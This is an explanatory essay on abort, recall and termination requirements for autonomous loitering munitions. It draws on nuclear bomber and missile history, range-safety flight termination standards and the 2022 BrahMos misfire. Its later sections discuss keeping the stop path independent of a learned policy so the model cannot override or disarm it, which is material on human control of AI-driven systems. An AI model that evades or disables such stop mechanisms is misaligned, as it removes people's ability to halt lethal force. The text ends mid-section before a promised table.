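# Abort and recall requirements for autonomous weapons that use learned models

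## What it means to abort or recall a weapon

An abort requirement is the part of a weapon's specification that states whether people can stop the weapon after release, how, and until when. Missile test ranges and nuclear bomber forces have worked with such requirements since the 1950s. The problem is harder for autonomous weapons because some of their behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from instructions written by engineers.

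The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse it with related terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. The usual starting point is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type designed to let operators step in and terminate an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The wording may change because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

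### One flight, from launch to impact

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead. It stays in the air for some time, identifies a target and then flies into it, much as Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes. Suppose an army has one similar to Fire Shadow, a British weapon. According to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*, Fire Shadow launches with a rocket booster, then flies by propeller, and has an endurance of six hours and a range of over 100 km. For this example, we assume that the army's weapon cruises at 40 metres a second and dives at 80, at an angle of 45 degrees; these figures are invented. An operator watches its video over a radio link.

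Before ignition, the crew can abort the launch by not pressing the button. Once the booster is burning, their options are poor, because a solid rocket cannot be shut off and the munition cannot turn back or circle during those few seconds. The fuze, which sets off the warhead, has not armed yet, so the crew can let the munition fall on ground they have kept clear, or destroy it if it heads elsewhere.

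While the munition is in flight and has no target in view yet, the operator can bring it home, leave it circling, disarm it, divert it to an empty field or destroy it. The option to bring it home is the first to be lost. From 100 km away, the return flight takes 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes), so after about five and a quarter hours in the air the munition no longer has enough fuel to return. Many munitions never have this option because they aren't designed to land, or to be safe to approach after landing. The Rogue 1 is an exception. According to an official of its manufacturer, Teledyne FLIR, its fuze lets the operator disarm and recover it during or after flight (Shephard Media, *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions*, 2025).

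Next the software picks out a vehicle and marks it as the target. Aborting is easy at this point because the operator only has to cancel the target, and the search continues. *Ground loitering munition*, an entry in the Estonian terminology database Sõnaveeb, defines the ground-based version of these weapons as able to abandon an attack and take a new assignment. But unless the abort also bars the cancelled target, the software may well choose it again on the next pass.

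The dive then starts 1,000 metres from the target and, at 80 metres a second, lasts 12.5 seconds. If the airframe can pull out with an acceleration of three times gravity, about 29.4 m/s², the radius of the turn is the speed squared divided by that acceleration, or 218 metres. Levelling out from a 45-degree dive takes 218 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 64 metres of height, and the diving munition loses that much height in 1.1 seconds. It can therefore still fly away until about 1.1 seconds before impact, ignoring trees, gusts and any delay in the order.

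Diverting the munition remains possible a little longer in theory. But half a second before impact, a full sideways pull shifts the point of impact by less than four metres, which is too little when the warhead's fragments are dangerous at thirty metres. Disarming can work almost until impact if the fuze allows it, but the airframe still hits at nearly 290 km/h. Destroying the munition in the air also works late, but the pieces continue along roughly the same path. If the destruct charge also sets off the warhead, it explodes only a few metres from where it would have hit.

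### Recall and termination are different machines

An abort stops an attack or flight, by any means, after it has begun but before it has its effect. A recall is an abort after which the weapon returns or waits and can be used again, as when it flies home, makes another circuit, or has its target cancelled. A termination is an abort that irreversibly ends flight or function, for instance by cutting thrust or breaking up the vehicle. Disarming can be either a recall or a termination, depending on whether the fuze can arm again.

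Test ranges care mostly about termination, because a vehicle that strays towards a town has to come down. They require a dedicated flight termination system. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, requires termination to be irrevocable once it has started. A vehicle may also have a recovery mode that works through its ordinary flight controls, but this is optional and does not replace the termination system.

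It makes sense to separate recall from termination because they are used in different conditions. A recall uses the engine, autopilot and navigation, so it works only if the aircraft is healthy. Termination is for when one of those systems has failed, perhaps in a way nobody understands yet. If an operator could reverse a termination, a fault or an enemy with a transmitter could reverse it too. One mechanism seldom serves both purposes, and if a specification requires only "an abort capability", the builder can supply whichever of the two is cheaper.

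Three more terms come from these older practices, and two of them carry more than one meaning.

In nuclear practice, "positive control" means that no attack happens without an explicit order. In range safety, it means a continuing ability to keep the risk to the public acceptable, which in practice means being able to terminate the flight. A weapon can meet one definition without meeting the other. A ballistic missile fired on a valid order meets the nuclear definition even though it cannot be turned back, while a target drone with a working termination system meets the range-safety definition regardless of what it has been authorised to do.

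A fail-safe design goes to a chosen safe state by itself when power, link or another needed part fails. The chosen state varies between systems. The US Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a "Fail Safe" scheme under which bombers would turn for home at a set point unless they received a "go" word, so their safe state was the flight back to base. The Range Commanders Council defines a fail-safe as a circuit that terminates the flight when control is lost, so the safe state is a wreck inside the hazard area. The council's glossary also defines "fail operational", which describes a system that keeps operating after a fault in a safe but possibly degraded mode, but a munition that continues its attack after a fault has not aborted.

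Lost link is the state in which commands can no longer reach the system. Jamming can cause it, and so can a hill.

### Missed and false terminations

An abort system can fail to stop a weapon that should stop, which is a missed termination, or stop one that should continue, which is a false termination. A missed termination may result in an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. After a false termination, the target escapes or the soldiers who were counting on the strike go without it.

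The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* addresses both errors by requiring that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it and never otherwise. The bomber scheme shows how a design can favour avoiding one error over the other. In tests the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war about one bomber in twenty would have turned round by mistake. The Air Force accepted this in exchange for a force it could launch on a doubtful warning, and hoped that better radios would reduce the mistakes.

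Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. For example, a timer might abort the attack after the radio link has been silent for a set period. If that period is one second, a working munition will turn back unnecessarily when a banked turn blocks its antenna for longer than that. If it is ten seconds, a munition that loses its link halfway through a 12.5-second dive will hit the ground before the timer runs out.

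Adding stop channels also tends to reduce either missed or false terminations at the expense of the other. Suppose a stop channel misses one real order in a hundred and triggers falsely at the same rate. If a weapon has two independent channels and either can stop it, missed terminations fall to 1 in 10,000, but false ones nearly double, to about 2 in 100. If both channels must agree, the two rates are reversed. Three channels with a majority vote bring both errors down to about 3 in 10,000, so spending more on hardware can ease the trade-off. These figures assume that the channels fail independently, but one jammer can block all three.

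On a test range the trade-off is easy, since a false termination usually only destroys the owner's vehicle, while a missed one may kill people on the ground. The Range Commanders Council still forbids any single fault that could block termination, and any that could trigger it accidentally and create an unacceptable safety risk. In combat, either error may kill people. The Department of Defense recognises this trade-off in its definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. A weapon that never engages anything does not count as a solution under that definition.

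### What a learned policy changes

Hand-written control logic consists of instructions and equations that engineers wrote. For the munition above, one instruction might be that when a valid abort order arrives, the munition pulls up if it is above 64 metres and otherwise steers for empty ground. Anyone who can read code can find that line, ask whether 64 is the right number, and change it.

A learned policy is a trained model that chooses a system's actions from its observations. The observations may be camera images, speed and height, and the actions may be fin movements or a decision to attack. The model computes its actions using thousands to billions of numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on recorded examples or in a simulator, scoring its actions, and adjusting the weights slightly to raise the score. The resulting policy may fly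 better than any program an engineer could write, but it contains no explicit instruction to obey an abort order. It responds properly to one only if training happened to reward that response, and testing is the only direct way to find out whether it does.

Testing cannot cover every input a weapon might meet. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256 to the power 10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of these are meaningless speckle, but the images that matter, such as a bus in low sun half behind a wall, are still too many for any test programme. Hand-written software also has too many possible inputs to test, but its branches divide them into groups. Every height above 64 metres takes the same path through the example rule, so a few tests on each side of that threshold tell an engineer much about the rest. A trained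 network has no such thresholds to test around, and two images that look the same to a person can produce different actions. Tests of a learned policy are therefore samples, and an enemy will use decoys and paint to look for cases outside them. The Department of Defense asks for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" in testing, a term that fits what the policy may do in those cases.

It matters a great deal which parts of the weapon use learned models. According to CSIS, AI already routinely recognizes targets and assists navigation in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone.

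In a weapon with learned perception, a neural network labels objects in the camera image, and ordinary code controls the flight. A labeling error can keep an abort from starting. If the network labels a bus as a truck, an operator who relies on the label sees no reason to send the abort order, and an automatic rule such as "break off if civilians appear" is not triggered. Once an order arrives, ordinary code carries it out.

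In learned flight control, a neural network moves the fins and the throttle. Even if the operator does everything right and the abort order arrives in time, the manoeuvre can fail, for example because the pull-out starts at a speed or angle that training seldom covered. The operator cannot then try again.

A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, and a planner built on one would turn a commander's goal into steps and tasks. It would fit naturally in the layer that CSIS calls orchestration, the software above the individual drones that assigns targets and tracks each drone's position. A munition may abort correctly while the planner, still working towards the original goal, sends another one at the same target. An abort at this level therefore has to cancel the task as well as the flight.

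### The parts of an abort requirement

Anyone writing a usable requirement has to answer six questions. The table shows the Range Commanders Council's answers for vehicles under test and what the buyer of the imagined munition would still have to decide.

| Part | On a US test range | For the imagined munition |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order it | Range safety staff, who work the console themselves | The operator alone, or also a commander or nearby friendly troops |
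| How the order arrives | By radio, normally as an "arm" command and then a "terminate" command | Over the video link, or over a radio of its own |
| What carries it out | Equipment that works independently of the vehicle's other systems | Autopilot, fuze, engine cut-off or destruct charge |
| How fast | Within 250 milliseconds of the command, for most ranges | For a pull-out, before the last 1.1 seconds of the dive |
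| How reliably | At least 0.999, with 95% confidence | One figure for missed terminations and another for false ones |
| What happens if no order arrives | With a fail-safe fitted and enabled, termination after a set period of silence | Carry on, circle, come home or self-destruct |

The answers depend on one another. At 80 metres a second, a weapon flies 20 metres in 250 milliseconds, and that allowance covers only the last step. The council tells ranges to add the delays from tracking, displays, the safety officer's reaction and the ground transmitter. An abort that works 999 times in 1,000 during the search may be worthless in the final second, so the buyer needs a reliability figure for each phase and each kind of stop.

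The last row is easy to misread because a munition may receive no abort order either when the operator is content with the attack or when jamming blocks the order. If the link carries only aborts, the receiver cannot tell the two cases apart. Ranges therefore send a monitor tone or regular messages for as long as the link is up, so that a fail-safe receiver can detect their absence and start its timer.

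## Choosing between permission to attack and an order to stop

A receiver that can detect when messages stop arriving still needs a rule for how to respond. A designer can build a weapon that attacks unless someone tells it to stop, or one that stops unless someone tells it to attack. The two behave alike as long as every message arrives. When a message is lost, the first continues an attack its operator wanted to stop, and the second breaks off an attack its operator wanted to continue.

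The choice between requiring permission to attack and relying on an order to stop comes before any choice of radio or destruct charge, because it determines which message has to arrive. Nuclear forces have used both defaults. Bombers turned back unless they were ordered to attack, while missiles, once launched, attack without any further order. People have argued about the missiles for decades.

### Bombers that turned back without a go order

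In 1958 the chief of staff of the US Air Force complained to the Joint Chiefs that radar gave only marginal warning of an attack, that decisions took too long, and that the bombers on alert lacked authority to launch. The bombers could be destroyed on their runways if they were held until an attack was certain, but sending them straight to their targets at every alarm could start a nuclear war over a false radar echo.

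The "Fail Safe" scheme, a form of positive control, separated take-off from attack. Crews took off on an alarm but turned back at a set point unless they received the "go" word. They needed no message to turn back, so they would do so whether their radio had failed, the frequency was jammed, or headquarters had never ordered an attack.

Crews could therefore rehearse a real mission. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, they always set out for the turnaround point without knowing whether the alert was a test. From September to December 1958, an exercise called Head Start kept nuclear-armed B-52s continuously in the air from a base in Maine, on a route over Canada and Greenland. The National Security Archive recounts that headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and that a "no test" version of the same message would have committed them to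 combat. A crew that stopped hearing the routine messages could also suspect a radio fault long before any attack order.

The scheme had two limits that carry over to other weapons. It governed the flight only up to the go order. After that, the bomber was an attack-by-default weapon, and stopping it would have taken a new message. The scheme also depended on a vehicle with enough fuel to turn back, which bombers had. They stayed on alert until their commander stood them down on 28 September 1991, according to a history by Strategic Air Command (1991), the Air Force command that ran them.

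### Missiles and the lock before launch

A ballistic missile cannot circle or turn back. One launched from the United States would reach Russia in about thirty minutes, and its engines would burn for only the first five. Allen and Levin (2024) point out in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that nobody can recall or deactivate any US nuclear missile in flight, whether ballistic or cruise, launched from land or sea.

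For missiles, people therefore have to give or refuse permission before launch. One way to enforce this is the permissive action link, an electronic lock in the warhead. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (Garwin, 1997) explains that no nuclear detonation can occur until the chain of command enters a code into the warhead, independently of whatever fires the missile or drops the bomb. A thief cannot set off a locked warhead, but once someone has entered the right code, the lock offers no protection against a mistaken order.

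Before launch, the whole system favors stopping. The Air Force requires redundant software safeguards that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable, according to the Arms Control Association. Crews also have cruder methods. In January 1984, a computer fault produced a message that a Minuteman III with three warheads was starting its own launch sequence. No one could have stopped the missile after it left the silo, and security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied any real risk, but War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* notes that the procedure existed because planners did not consider the risk to be zero.

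### The dispute over a destruct command

Missiles on test flights carry termination systems, but deployed nuclear missiles do not. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel argued that they should. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to immediately try to "render harmless or destroy" its own weapon after an accident. Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do that in flight.

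Frankel proposed a "destructive action link", named after the permissive action link. Sensors near the silos and on satellites would detect a launch and alert a control centre. People with the authority to order a launch would decide whether to abort it. Satellites would relay a coded order to the missile, and the missile or its warhead would destroy itself. The radio is the easy part. Frankel calculated that a transmitter in high orbit would need no more than 12 watts.

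Frankel wanted the warhead destroyed in a way the other side could verify. Disarming it silently would be cheapest, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might fire back. One possibility was a very small nuclear explosion far above the earth, whose X-rays that country's satellites could detect. A conventional explosion might be faked while the warhead flew on.

Such a system is meant to address three kinds of mistake: an accidental launch, a launch by a crew without authority, and an attack that a government orders because of a false warning. Frankel estimated that a destruct command would give leaders about twenty more minutes to find out whether a warning was real. Allen and Levin give an example of a false warning from 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on high clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false.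 Allen and Levin argue that if Petrov had followed his training and the Soviet Union had retaliated, the commanders would have understood their error within minutes but been unable to undo it.

General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, raised the main objection before Frankel's paper, warning that people who knew the mechanism could use it to turn the weapons into duds. The command refused to put destruct charges on operational missiles for fear that the Soviets would find a way to set them all off in flight. The objection depends mostly on scale, since an accident probably involves one missile or a few, whereas a stolen set of codes might disarm a country in the middle of a war. The missiles also deter an enemy less if it merely believes that it has the codes. Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as remarking that a president would want to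 hear that there is no risk.

Frankel replied that guessing the code is hopeless if the missile accepts only a few attempts. With a 32-bit code and 100 tries allowed, the chance of success is about one in 43 million. Theft is harder to rule out, but commanders could store the codes for different missiles in different places, or split each code so that a thief would have to rob two centres. Once leaders had irrevocably decided on war, they could also send a second code that permanently switches off the destruct system. Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason left to reject the idea on national security grounds.

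That seems too strong. The switch-off code protects only missiles whose launch nobody will want to reverse, and Frankel explicitly excluded missiles launched on warning so that those launches could be reversed. Those missiles would fly with the destruct system live during what may be a real attack, and a stolen destruct code would work against every one of them. Split codes and better encryption reduce this risk considerably, and Allen and Levin think modern technology reduces it enough to include an abort in Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman. Even they assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

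Leaders may also launch more readily if they can recall what they launch. US bomber operations in the 1950s suggest that this happens, although Frankel thought forty years of nuclear history made it unlikely. In March 1958 the Air Force chief ordered that the alert force launch automatically in a defence emergency, reasoning that it could be recalled. Time reported that the United States had put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 to reinforce its diplomacy. Being able to recall the bombers made each of these flights safer, but it probably also made such flights more common.

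The retired submarine commanders Frankel spoke to objected that extra equipment makes a weapon less reliable. At the time, thousands of nuclear weapons on Navy vessels had no permissive action links, and the commanders adamantly opposed the links. When forced to choose, they somewhat preferred a destruct system, because it would not prevent a captain from firing.

Garwin proposed reversing the default, so that a submarine's missile would destroy itself after launch unless the command authorities had supplied an authorisation code. By agreement, the hardware would also inform Russia when they supplied it. The code would go to the submarine, so the missile would need no radio receiver and an enemy would have no destruct signal to steal. But this design would catch only unauthorised launches. If a president authorised an attack on a false alarm, nothing could stop the missile afterwards. An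 enemy who cut a submarine off from its commanders would also disable its missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that Garwin regarded launching under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence.

### The BrahMos accident of 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and hurt nobody. Pakistani radar detected it at 18:43:43 local time. It crossed the border three minutes and two seconds later and hit the ground three minutes and 44 seconds after that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). Indian officials placed the launch nearly 175 km from where the radar first detected the missile, which would add at least three minutes of flight.

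Pakistan's air defence centre reportedly grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and put strike aircraft on high alert. India made no public statement for two days. The Wire reported that the Indian government later told a court the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation".

The safeguards before launch had failed. India at first blamed a technical malfunction. Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes that a court of inquiry then found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and that the air force dismissed them. In 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained plugged into a junction box (Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*).

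Analysts disagree about whether anyone could have stopped the missile in flight. The Federation of American Scientists found that the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, which left no way to abort. Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian security, told South Asian Voices (2022) that the test managers would have had a self-destruct option and more than enough time to use it within the first minute. Analysts who spoke to The Wire also believed the missile had one and wondered why its crew had not used it. Pakistan's government put the question to India in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Press Information Department, 2022). India's explanations of the launch do not resolve the dispute. The federation's account seems more likely than O'Donnell's, because he was describing a test, where destruct equipment is normal, and this was a combat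 missile that launched during an inspection.

A destruct charge alone would not have been enough. Someone also has to notice the launch, track the missile and have the authority to act within a few minutes, and India's defence minister told parliament that officials only "later learnt" where the missile had landed. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary suggested that India and Pakistan could set their missiles' guidance to empty desert by default, much as the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to aim theirs at the open ocean. A missile launched by accident would then fly somewhere it could do little damage, with no need for a radio command.

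### Which mistake costs more

Suppose an army launches 1,000 loitering munitions and jamming blocks one message in ten. In 950 cases the attack is valid, and in the other 50 the commander decides it should not go ahead.

If the munitions attack by default, the commander sends 50 stop orders and five don't arrive, so 10% of the cancelled attacks happen anyway. All 950 valid attacks proceed. If the munitions stop by default, the commander sends 950 go orders and 95 don't arrive, so 10% of the valid attacks don't happen. None of the 50 cancelled attacks takes place.

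Stopping by default therefore loses 95 valid attacks and prevents five wrong ones. It is the better choice if one wrong attack is more than 19 times as bad as one lost valid attack. In general, let *q* be the share of launches that the commander will want to cancel, *p* the share of messages that fail, *W* the harm from a wrong attack and *L* the harm from losing a valid one. The average harm per launch is *q × p × W* if the weapon attacks by default and *(1 − q) × p × L* if it stops by default. Stopping by default does less harm when *W / L* is greater than *(1 − q) / q*.

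The break-even ratio does not depend on the failure rate *p*. If jamming blocks 30% of messages, requiring an order to stop leads to 15 wrong attacks, while requiring permission leads to 285 lost ones, and the ratio is still 19. Heavier jamming makes both designs worse but does not change which is better, as long as it affects both kinds of order equally.

The formula also partly explains why the Air Force treated bombers and missiles differently. Bombers took off on doubtful warnings, most of which would prove false, so *q* was close to one and stopping by default was the obvious choice. Missiles were to launch only after a deliberate order, which makes *q* small and raises the break-even ratio. But wrongly attacking and wrongly stopping would both do so much harm that a small change in the estimate of *q* can reverse the answer.

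In practice, jamming will affect go orders and stop orders unequally, because an enemy under attack gains only by blocking go orders. If half the go orders fail and only a tenth of the stop orders do, stopping by default loses 475 valid attacks to prevent five wrong ones, and the break-even ratio rises to 95.

Timing matters as well. Suppose the commander learns about 40 of the 50 bad attacks before the final dive and about the other ten only during it, for instance because a bus pulls up beside the target. With one message in ten still failing, three designs give these results:

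| Design | Wrong attacks | Valid attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks unless it receives a stop order | 5 | 0 |
| Needs a go order before the dive, with no way to stop afterwards | 9 | 95 |
| Needs a go order before the dive, and still obeys a stop order during it | about 1 | 95 |

The middle design is worse on both counts than attacking by default. In nine of the ten late cases, the weapon receives its go order and cannot be called back, like a nuclear missile after an authorised launch. A weapon that requires permission to attack therefore still needs an abort. The bottom row is somewhat optimistic, because it is calculated as if a stop order sent during a dive of a few seconds were as likely to work as one sent earlier.

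### The choice for an autonomous weapon

For a munition that searches for vehicles near a town, stopping by default seems the better rule, because a wrong attack may kill a busload of people, while losing a valid attack usually means that a truck gets away. Recall complements this rule because, if a go order is lost and the munition can fly home, the army may be able to try again the next day. The natural specification is the bottom row of the table, which requires permission for each target and then an abort that works for as long into the dive as the airframe allows.

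Attacking by default, with a crew able to stop the attack, is easier to justify for a gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles. The gun has seconds to fire, few other objects in the open sea resemble its targets, and the ship may sink if one go order is lost. When the same ship is in a harbour with airliners overhead, *q* rises, so commanders should choose the default for each mission.

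Learned perception makes *q* hard to know. If 1% of the targets a network picks are wrong, the break-even ratio is 99. If 20% are wrong, it is 4. A network's error rate might rise from 1% to 20% when an army takes it to a new region, and the army may not find out until afterwards. Munitions with the same network also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may all mislabel the same type of bus. Under an attack-by-default rule, the operators would have to send each one a stop order in time. Under a stop-by-default rule, they only have to withhold permission, but this helps only if they check the target themselves instead of relying on the network's label.

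A stop-by-default requirement also has to name a safe place for the weapon to go while it still has the fuel to get there. In August 2026 India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian Harop loitering munition had accidentally struck Pakistan's Kirana Hills, which *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes as a nuclear site. The munition had been searching for a radar during India's Operation Sindoor, failed to find it and ran critically low on fuel. A munition that low on fuel will soon come down whether or not anyone has given it permission to attack.

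## Building a termination system separate from the vehicle's controls

Whichever default a designer picks, the equipment that carries out the stop has to work on a vehicle that is already behaving incorrectly. Test ranges therefore put a second, much simpler system on the vehicle, with its own receivers, batteries and wiring, and use it only to end the flight. RCC 319-25, the June 2025 edition of the Range Commanders Council's standard, describes how to build such a system. It applies whenever a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs one.

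### From the safety officer to the terminating action

Before a termination, tracking equipment shows the safety officer where the vehicle is heading, and a console shows the condition of the termination system, including its battery voltages and the strength of the radio signal it receives. The council also requires the displays to show that new data is still arriving, because a frozen screen can be mistaken for a steady flight.

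If the vehicle threatens a protected area such as a town, the officer operates a switch and a ground transmitter sends the order. An older rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, treats everything from the switch to the antenna as part of the command system. The copy on CustomsMobile lists software, power supplies and air conditioning, the last presumably because the transmitter could fail if it overheated.

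The termination signal has to reach the vehicle at least 12 decibels stronger than the receiver needs, which is about 16 times the power. This margin has to hold across 95% of the directions around the vehicle, because a vehicle that needs stopping may be tumbling, with its antennas pointing anywhere.

The receiver accepts a "terminate" command only after a valid "arm" command. Interference or an operator's mistake would therefore have to produce both commands in that order to end a flight by accident. Protecting against deliberate forgery requires a secure receiver. Once the receiver has the complete command, it must respond within 25 milliseconds. Its output goes directly to the arming devices, so the vehicle's own computer cannot delay or drop it.

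An arming device keeps the termination charges safe while people work on the vehicle, either with a mechanical barrier or by interrupting power to the firing circuit. Crews normally arm it before they arm the engine's ignition circuits, so the engine cannot start while the termination system is disarmed. If the engine starts only after release, as on a missile dropped from an aircraft, an interlock has to block ignition until both arming devices are ready. The munition imagined earlier could follow the same rule, with a booster that cannot ignite until the termination system is armed.

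The last step depends on the vehicle. On a solid rocket, a charge splits the casing to release the pressure and end the thrust. The charge must break the propellant, without detonating it, into pieces small enough that they do not explode dangerously when they hit the ground. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the system ruptures the tanks or, where the range accepts the risk of an intact impact, closes the fuel valves. On an aircraft, the system can force the control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding, which the council says may be preferable to using explosives. In each case, the debris must miss every protected area even in the worst expected wind.

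A propeller-driven loitering munition most resembles the aircraft flown on test ranges. Cutting its motor and jamming its fins would bring it down quickly, but the wreck would contain a live warhead unless the same signal also disarmed the fuze. Range crews know the ground below is clear, but an army flying over a contested town does not, so the army needs to choose the terminating action more carefully.

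### What the standard demands and why

Termination must be irrevocable, and the surest way to make it so is with a physical change. A stray message or a restart can clear a "stopped" flag in a computer's memory, but no later fault can repair a split casing. For a weapon, this is a reason to use a latch or a burnt-out link in the fuze rather than a software setting.

A reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence means the builder must show, with that confidence, that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000, so its best estimate must be higher than 0.999. The figure is a prediction, because demonstrating it by trial alone would take thousands of successful terminations. The council accepts it as met if the builder follows the council's design rules, tests the components under harsher conditions than they should meet in flight, and checks the whole system before flight. The figure covers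 only equipment, not the chance that the safety officer hesitates or looks at the wrong screen.

No single failure may disable the termination system. Builders normally meet this rule by installing two complete sets of equipment, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. The two sets sit as far apart as possible, ideally on opposite sides of the vehicle and facing different ways, so that one fire or shock does not destroy both. The council allows exceptions for simple passive parts such as antennas, and for a destruct charge if it has a separate detonator at each end.

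The rule on false terminations is looser. It allows a single fault to cause one if the termination endangers nobody and the vehicle's owner formally accepts the risk of losing the mission. In combat, soldiers waiting for the strike may bear that risk, so a manufacturer should not be the one to accept it.

Some of the detailed rules reverse ordinary engineering practice. Most electronic equipment has fuses that cut the power when something goes wrong, but a termination circuit must not contain any fuse that could disable it during an erratic flight. Similarly, a component that fails its self-test must keep operating. These rules keep a damaged system running because it may still be able to stop the vehicle.

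The system must also work independently of everything else on board, because the fault that sends a vehicle off course may also cut its power or crash its computer. The council permits a few shared connections, for example to send data to the ground or to shut down the engine. If the termination system and the engine controls share a fuel valve, their circuits must be electrically isolated.

Range safety staff control all of this, including the consoles during the countdown. The owner loses an expensive vehicle whenever someone terminates a flight, so they have a reason to wait a few more seconds. A builder who cannot meet a requirement must apply for a waiver if the shortfall raises the risk significantly, and the range reviews any permanent waiver before every flight. If a termination system shows a fault in flight, approval for all later flights lapses until the safety office accepts a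 written explanation. Without rules like these, a programme that is late and over budget could easily give up its abort capability gradually.

### Aircraft that keep flying on their own

A radio-controlled aircraft without an autopilot is fairly easy to make safe. The range requires it to become unstable when it loses its control link, so that it falls inside the area the range has cleared. An autopilot removes this protection because it can keep the aircraft flying, level and steady, with nobody in control. The problem is worst with a crewed aircraft converted into a target, because it is large and was designed to fly a long way.

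For these aircraft, the Range Commanders Council requires at least one termination path that is independent of the ordinary control link. If there is only one, the control link must also be able to terminate the flight, and the council counts the two together as redundant. The independent path is primary, and the control link cannot override it or cause it to fail. If the builder installs two independent paths, the control link does not need a terminate function.

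Termination commands have to take priority over the autopilot's commands because the control link also carries commands to keep flying. Suppose the termination system pushes the elevator hard over while the autopilot continues to send "hold level" to the same motor. If the motor responds to whichever signal came last, the aircraft may wobble onward for miles. The termination system therefore has to cut the autopilot off from the motor.

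The designer can set the fail-safe on such an aircraft to act only when both radio links are lost, so that one faulty receiver does not trigger its destruction. The council warns that the communications equipment may not recognise that it has lost the control link. This could happen, for example, if a faulty unit keeps repeating the last good message, and the fail-safe would then fail to act.

### Keeping the stop path out of the model

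The stop path must not run through a learned policy, which poses the same problem as an autopilot, with the added difficulty that nobody can read its logic.

If the abort order is fed into the network as another input, a network trained to respond to it may pass every test and still fail in use. The order is one number among thousands of pixel values, and the fin movements depend on all of them. A strange enough camera image might produce the wrong movement even though the order arrived perfectly.

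In the separate design, the receiver acts on parts the model cannot control. On the imagined munition, it could open a relay that cuts power to the motor, switch the fins to a second driver circuit, and release a latch that makes the fuze safe. The model can keep calculating fin movements, but its commands no longer reach the fins.

Even then, the stop path may still depend on the model through supporting functions that are easy to overlook. For instance, the termination system might not arm until it receives a "launch complete" signal from the computer running the model. When arming happens after the vehicle starts to move, the council forbids relying on a vehicle system whose failure could prevent arming, such as the guidance computer, unless that system meets the same standards as the termination equipment.

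Switching off the termination system is just as sensitive. A rocket's onboard computer may disarm the system once the rocket can no longer reach a populated area, but the council then treats the code that does this as safety-critical software, which needs independent checking and must have no undocumented features. Nobody can document every feature of a network with millions of weights, so a learned policy should have no way to disarm the equipment that stops it.

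Separation also makes the weapon easier to update. The council requires new approval for any change to an approved termination system. If the abort order ran through the model, each retraining would be such a change, and engineers would have to validate the abort again. With a separate path, they can retrain the model without doing so, as long as the new version does not fly so differently that the terminating action no longer works.

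A separate termination system protects only the ability to terminate. If the learned policy has to fly the munition home, a recall is only as dependable as the policy. A simpler autopilot could handle the return flight instead, but it would add some weight and expense.

### When two receivers have to agree

If a fail-safe terminates the flight when the radio signal is lost, one broken receiver could destroy a working vehicle. The Range Commanders Council therefore lets designers connect the two receivers so that neither terminates the flight on loss of signal alone.

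Each receiver sends the other an "inhibit" signal while its own radio link and power supply are good. If receiver A loses its link to the ground, it stops sending its inhibit signal and is ready to terminate the flight, but it cannot do so while it still receives B's signal. If B loses its link too, both signals stop and both receivers terminate the flight. A receiver with a failing battery also stops sending its signal, so the other can terminate the flight alone if it later detects a fault.

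This agreement rule applies only to the fail-safe, which needs both receivers to act when no signal arrives. The fail-safe must never interfere with a command from the ground, so either receiver can carry out a command by itself.

Suppose each receiver has a 0.001 chance of wrongly detecting a fault during a flight and a 0.999 chance of detecting a real one. If their errors are independent, the chance that both raise a false alarm is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that both detect a real fault is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. Requiring both receivers to agree therefore makes false terminations a thousand times rarer but roughly doubles the rate of missed ones, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

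The receivers are rarely independent, though. They may share an antenna, run the same software or lose the signal together when the aircraft banks. The table shows what happens if a tenth of each receiver's errors, or all of them, come from causes that affect both.

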